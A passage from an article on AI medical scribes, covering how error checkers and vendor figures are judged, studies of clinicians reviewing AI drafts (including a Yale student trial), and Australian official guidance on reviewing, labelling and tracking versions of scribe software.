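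A checker that detects only false statements could also encourage worse drafts. A vendor could raise its score by having the software delete every doubtful sentence, including the true ones, and the omissions wouldn't lower the score.

Vendors' own figures need particular care. Abridge reports a 97% detection rate, but it chose the test, and the rate doesn't cover omissions. Aslim and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a much older general model, scored 82% on the same test. Fox and colleagues describe another vendor's study, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. A buyer should ask who counted the errors and how, because the counting method can change the rate this much.

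### Helping clinicians review their drafts

Abridge's links from note to transcript should make it quicker to check a statement that looks wrong. Reviewers in the g-AMIE study, who had the transcript on screen, consistently corrected invented facts. But if the draft leaves out Marsh's dizziness, Dr Lind has no sentence to click on. No study seems to have compared the share of errors reviewers catch with and without these links.

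Software could also mark statements it rates as uncertain. Abridge already grades unsupported statements by how much the transcript backs them and how much harm they could do, but it corrects or removes them automatically. Showing the grades to clinicians might draw their attention to the riskiest lines, but it might also make them trust the unmarked lines too much, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done when the software failed to mark a cancer.

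Warnings about missing items might help more with omissions. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* describes a tool that prompts nurses for the standard parts of an incident report and shows them what is missing. The prompts seem to have made reports more complete, although the study didn't measure harm to patients. But an incident report has a fixed list of contents, and no standard list would have included Marsh's cough.

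Clinicians could also form their own view before they see the draft. Talwalkar (2026) tested this with first-year medical students at Yale in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*. All 104 students wrote a note about a simulated visit, and 47 of them then received an AI draft for the same visit and revised their own note as they saw fit. Senior students scored both versions without knowing which was which.

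The AI drafts made little difference to the scores. The largest change was in the section on the patient's main complaint, where the average fell from 69.1 to 59.6 out of 100. Only 8 of the 47 AI drafts included the duration of the symptom in that section, and some students seem to have copied the omission. Still, 26 of the 47 students agreed that the AI draft had left out important details.

Talwalkar's team suggests that having already written a note may have protected the students, but the study can't test this because no group saw the AI draft first. The study also doesn't show that drafts help weaker students. Nine of the 12 students with the lowest scores improved and 8 of the 12 or so with the highest scores got worse, but chance variation in the scoring would produce the same pattern.

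Writing a whole note first would also use up the time that an AI scribe saves. Dr Lind could instead take a few seconds to jot down "dizzy, cough, halve furosemide, losartan, bloods in two weeks" before opening the draft, then check the draft against that list. A similar list of facts improved Fox's automated checker. Nobody seems to have tested this with practising doctors.

### What official guidance asks for

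Australia has some of the more detailed official advice. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) advises clinicians to review every AI output for accuracy, ideally during the visit or as it ends. That timing makes sense because the check relies on memory.

The Commission's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), a companion document on AI scribes, advises clinicians to look for missing information and excessive summarising as well as hallucinations, and to keep notes on how the software performs. It also advises them to report near misses to their organisation, and any decline in quality to the developer as well.

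The Commission also wants clinicians to label records that AI helped to create. Labels would let an auditor find those notes, but might not show which version of the software produced them. The Commission warns that clinicians may not hear about updates, and Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three products they tested. Without version numbers, an auditor who finds more errors in June than in March can't easily tell whether an update caused the increase.

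Some updates could also change a product's legal status. Under the Commission's guidance, an AI scribe that adds its own recommended tests or treatments to a summary is a medical device subject to Australia's device regulations.

Neither document sets a sample size or an acceptable error rate, or explains how to measure what clinicians miss. The Commission recommends regular performance reviews, but a clinic could hold them monthly without ever comparing a note with a recording.
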